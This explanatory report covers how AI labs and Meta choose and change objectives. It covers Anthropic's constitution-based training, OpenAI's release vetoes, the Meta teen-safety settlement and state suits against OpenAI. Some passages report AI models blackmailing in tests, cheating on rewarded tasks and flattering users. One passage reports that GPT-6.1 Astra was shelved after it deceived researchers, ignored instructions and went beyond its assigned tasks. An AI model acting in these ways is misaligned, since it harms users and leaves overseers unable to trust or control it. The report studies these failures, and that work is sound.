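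The AI judge correctly kept only examples in which the model resisted temptation, but filtering this way produced only a modest improvement because the judge checked what the model did and not why. Filtering by scores from Anthropic's preference model, its reward model for human preferences, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations.

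Using an AI to rewrite training responses helped more than using it to judge them. To make the advice examples, Claude drafted a response, compared it with the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it to fit. The rate of misbehaviour after training was about 1% with this rewriting and 19% without it. Rewriting can add reasoning that none of the model's existing responses contain, while a filter can only select among those responses.

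Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour, although its training examples never put the AI in a dilemma. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on such documents also improved audit scores, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

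These results are the best evidence here that a substitute can improve behaviour beyond the measure used in training. But they come from one company's models, and the audit is itself an automatic measure that covers a limited set of problems. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating, so a lab would still have to fix those rewards one by one.

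Training with the constitution also relies on a proxy, because it uses an AI's interpretation of the text. If Claude misreads a principle when it rewrites an example, the next model will learn the misreading. A lab can look for such errors with tests that it keeps out of training. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas resembling its blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail on that test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had no such training, so its low blackmail score was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

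## What makes a company change its objective?

A company can have a better metric and still make its decisions with the old one. As long as the old metric looks good, changing the objective requires someone with the power to override it. Executives and safety reviewers sometimes have that power. Courts and state officials can also force a change, and an agreement that covers rivals can reduce what each company loses by changing.

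### Executives and release vetoes

A chief executive can change an objective faster than anyone else, because one decision can affect the ranking formula, the launch rules and the goals that determine staff pay. YouTube's leaders accepted a 20% fall in daily views in 2012, and Zuckerberg announced in 2018 that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In both cases, the leaders trusted another metric more and expected the change to benefit the company eventually. But an executive can also use their authority to protect a metric, as Zuckerberg did in 2020 when he set the condition that delayed Stepanov's proposal on reshares.

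A release veto lets a failed test or a group of reviewers stop a launch. OpenAI promised something close to this in May 2025, after it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, so a bad result didn't directly block a release. OpenAI said it would now treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to acting on rough measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy.

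OpenAI's promise shifts the burden of proof. At Facebook, Stepanov's team had to show that its safety change would not materially reduce interactions. Under OpenAI's new rule, a model that increases daily use still has to pass a review of its behaviour. But OpenAI didn't say who has the final say, or how worried testers had to be before they could stop a launch.

That threshold matters because a veto also stops good releases. Suppose 2 of every 20 candidate models have a serious flaw, and testers object to 80% of the flawed models and 15% of the sound ones. On average, they would block 1.6 flawed models and 2.7 sound ones. The veto is worth having only if blocking a flawed model prevents at least 1.7 times as much harm as blocking a sound one causes. Managers can estimate how many users and how much revenue a delay loses, but they can't observe the harm a blocked model would have done, so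 they will hear more about the veto's drawbacks than its benefits.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal testing, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, writes Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing The Wall Street Journal. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

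This is good evidence that OpenAI kept part of its promise. Deception was on the 2025 list, and the company gave up a model that seemed more capable than the one it was selling. But it reportedly did so because the model failed tests, which doesn't show that reviewers overruled a good A/B result. A model that exceeds its instructions can also cause security breaches and lawsuits, so managers had strong reasons to stop it whatever users thought. The delay also hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before.

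A flattering model that customers love and that raises daily use would be a harder test. OpenAI did release the less flattering GPT-5 three months after making its promise. But that autumn, reviewers who wanted to block a popular model for its personality would have had to argue against the goal of raising daily users by 5%, usually with weaker evidence than the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

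### The Meta settlement

Courts and state officials can force a change that a company's managers don't want. The Oakland trial at which Béjar testified ended on 26 August 2026, eight days after it began, when Meta settled with a large group of state attorneys general. The states had alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked, and that it misled the public about the risks. Meta denied this and admitted no wrongdoing.

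Reports give different totals for the settlement. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) counts 52 attorneys general, and Meta (2026) told investors that the payments would total about $18 billion. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, examined the signed agreement and found 51 attorneys general and a maximum of $17.2 billion. Much of the difference comes from Texas's separate $1 billion settlement. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also reaches about $18 billion by counting both deals.

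| Payment in the signed agreement | Guaranteed | Only if rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ten yearly instalments | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion |
| Separate claims over shared Facebook data | $459 million | – |
| States' legal costs | $75 million | – |
| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion |

The guaranteed instalments are about $1.17 billion a year. That is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Meta will owe the same guaranteed amount whether or not its feed becomes less compulsive, so the payments themselves give it no reason to rank posts differently, though the threat of more lawsuits may influence its future decisions.

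The settlement also requires changes to the product. These are the main ones for users under 18:

| Feature | Default setting | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | A parent can raise the limit |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent can lift the block |
| Numbers of likes | Hidden | A parent can show them |
| Feed | Personalised | The teenager or a parent can choose a chronological feed |
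| Autoplay | On | The teenager or a parent can turn it off |

Most of these terms cap use or add choices, and none changes the personalised feed's objective. The chronological feed shows only accounts the teenager follows. Meta must offer it within ten days of identifying a new teen account, then every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Meta may not preselect an answer. A teenager who ignores the reminders keeps the personalised feed. Meta must also interrupt repeated exposure to some kinds of post, such as those that idealise certain bodies, which restricts the results of ranking without changing its objective.

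*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, makes the same criticism. It calls the terms an improvement but says that Meta can still collect data on teenagers' behaviour and use it to keep them on the app.

The daily limit could still make engagement less valuable to Meta. Suppose three teenagers would use its apps for 30, 100 and 240 minutes a day, and a new ranking formula would raise each figure by 10%. Without a limit, Meta gains 37 minutes a day (3 + 10 + 24). With a two-hour limit, it gains only 13, because the heaviest user has already reached the limit. Meta then has less reason to make the feed more compulsive for heavy users, but just as much reason to bring lighter users back more often.

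The settlement may limit minutes rather than ranking partly because minutes are easier to check. An auditor can see whether an app stops after two hours. A duty to rank posts by what is good for teenagers would need an agreed way to measure what is good for them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison with contracts explains why people rarely write duties that a court can't verify.

Another possible reason is the US Constitution's protection of speech. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) argues that this protection rules out many of the laws states have proposed, and that settlements let officials get around it. She objects that affected users, including children, have no real chance to challenge the settlements. The law is unsettled on how far the protection extends to feeds. According to PPC Land, a federal judge ruled in August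 2026 that personalised feeds for minors are not protected speech.

Meta also accepted limits on only a small part of its business. Lyons testified that teenagers bring in about 2% of its revenue, which would be roughly $4 billion in 2025. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that a state could get Meta to accept similar limits for adults.

### What the auditor can check

The states and Meta jointly choose an independent auditor, whom Meta pays. For five years the auditor has access to Meta's staff, internal documents and raw data, and reports each year on whether Meta is following the agreement. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to fix it and get the auditor's approval. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

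In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the audits but pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. He said parents then couldn't use the data to judge how safe the apps are. The agreement partly addresses this by requiring a public summary of each report, but the summary will leave out anything confidential, which could include the figures parents would most want.

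Béjar's more basic objection is that the deal should include "effectiveness obligations", which would require Meta to show a substantial change in the harm young people experience, as measured by someone independent. Supporters of the deal reply that the auditor will do some of this. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids* promises regular checks that the changes are "working as intended".

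The terms support Béjar more than his critics. They include numerical targets for procedures:

- Within a year, any age check that Meta buys from another company may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds, and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, for adults.
- Meta must aim to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful posts in English or Spanish within six hours.

There is no similar target for sleep, anxiety or compulsive use. Meta must also interrupt teenagers with a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use and with longer pauses after 60 and 90 minutes in a day. It must give the auditor data on how well the pauses work, but it can meet its duty to improve them by assessing them, considering changes and recording why it rejected them. Meta could therefore comply fully without making teenagers any better off.

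Other critics say the settlement relies too much on parents. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that companies should design safe products instead of leaving parents to police their children. This objection applies better to the feed than to the daily limit. If a parent does nothing, the feed is still ranked by engagement, whereas the daily limit and the night block stay in force unless a parent loosens them.

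The states' best reply is that the changes will arrive within months, as the California Attorney General's Office stresses in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A full trial and appeals might have produced stronger terms, or none. Meta also agreed to a stricter default than a court had ordered in New Mexico's separate suit, where the ceiling for users under 18 was 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

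It is too early to know whether the settlement's terms work. According to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), the chronological feed is due within four months of the settlement taking effect, most other measures within six, and the main age checks within a year. The feed is therefore due by late December 2026 and most other measures by late February 2027.

### How a legal limit can become a proxy

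Once a court enforces a number, the company has a reason to improve that number instead of the outcome it stands for. The daily limit counts most time on Facebook and Instagram but excludes messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes. A teenager who has used up the two hours on short videos can still watch four 25-minute ones, and Meta would count only 120 of the 220 minutes spent on the app.

PPC Land calls this an explicit incentive to move teenagers towards longer videos. Under the agreement, compilations of short clips and videos padded with silence don't count as long, and Meta may not suggest a long video when someone reaches the limit. But these rules don't stop the ordinary feed from favouring long videos earlier in the day. YouTube's creators made longer videos when watch time began to matter, so creators on Instagram may do the same.

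Parents who use Meta's supervision tools will see time spent on long videos and messages separately, which would help them notice such a shift. An auditor could also notice it by comparing total time with counted time. A rise in total time wouldn't prove that the limit had failed, because a long documentary may be a better use of an evening than a hundred short clips.

The target for answering reports has a similar weakness. Meta can reach 90% by hiring more reviewers, or by deciding faster and wrongly rejecting more reports. Teenagers can appeal when Meta finds no violation, so the share of appeals that succeed would help to show which of these Meta had done.

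### State action over ChatGPT

State officials have started to ask similar questions about chatbots. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on user engagement, retention, the treatment of minors and sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence and doesn't establish that a company broke the law. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

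On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency.

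The states' claims remain allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI chose a version of GPT-4o that brought people back more often, which supports part of the states' claim about engagement but doesn't show that the company wanted people to become dependent.

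The cases could reveal more about training than labs normally publish. EPIC notes that the states' case against Meta relied heavily on internal research they obtained through the courts. Similar documents from OpenAI might show how much weight it gave to approval and who objected.

Revealing an objective is easier than changing it, though. Because the main charge is deception, OpenAI could answer much of it by making more modest claims about safety. Copying Meta's daily limit would also do little, because OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and harmful advice can fit into a much shorter conversation. To reduce sycophancy, a settlement would have to require OpenAI to test models for sycophancy before release or restrict how it trains them on approval. Either requirement would bring courts closer to the objective itself than the Meta case did.

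OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". A company has good reason to ask for this if it expects to lose users by changing alone, but also if it wants to delay any change.

### Limits that tighten if rivals join

Meta used the same argument in announcing its settlement. "When teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another," it wrote. If so, a company that limits use on its own loses customers and does teenagers little good. Under the agreement, Meta's limits therefore depend partly on what Snap, TikTok and YouTube do.

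| Limit for users under 18 | If Meta acts alone | If all three rivals accept equivalent duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long both limits last | Five years | Ten years |

A rival can meet the condition by settling with a state, coming under a law that imposes similar duties, or adopting those duties voluntarily and having an auditor certify that it complies. It must also accept comparable age checks and at least five years of audits. A new app has to join too if it attracts at least 5 million American teenagers a month for an average of 30 minutes a day and keeps this up for four months. This rule excludes chatbots, so teenagers could move their time to ChatGPT without affecting the condition.

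This condition protects Meta from the cost of moving first, but it gives rivals little reason to follow. Suppose the one-hour limit would cost each company $300 million a year if they all adopted it, and cost Meta another $200 million if it acted alone and teenagers moved elsewhere. The condition spares Meta the extra $200 million. A rival that refuses avoids its own $300 million loss and also keeps Meta's stricter limit from taking effect.

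The states therefore have to apply the pressure, and the settlement pays them the extra $5.02 billion only if all three rivals accept the time limits and the most profitable ones also agree to comparable payments. Keller writes that she has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose specific rules on its competitors. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms* lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms. But a standard that benefits Meta could still protect teenagers, so the terms need judging on their effects as well as on Meta's motives.

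Meta's settlement gives some support to the idea that companies fear moving first. Meta accepted a two-hour limit regardless of what its rivals did, but a one-hour limit only if they joined. It would also owe the states $5 billion more if its rivals joined, which suggests that it either values equal terms highly or doesn't expect to pay. The settlement doesn't show which, and Meta would benefit from restrictions on its rivals even if it didn't fear losing users to them.

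By early December 2026, Meta's rivals had not given it what it asked for. TikTok settled with Alabama about a month after Meta's deal, agreeing to pay $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Its promises resemble Meta's and sometimes copy the wording, but Keller judges them considerably weaker. YouTube and Snap did not appear to have announced equivalent deals, so the stricter limits had apparently not been triggered.

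Alabama may have given TikTok easier terms than Meta, which could loosen Meta's own terms there. If a state that settled with Meta later gives one of the three rivals easier terms on age checks, time limits or audits, it must ease Meta's duties to match. This requirement discourages states from offering those rivals easier terms.
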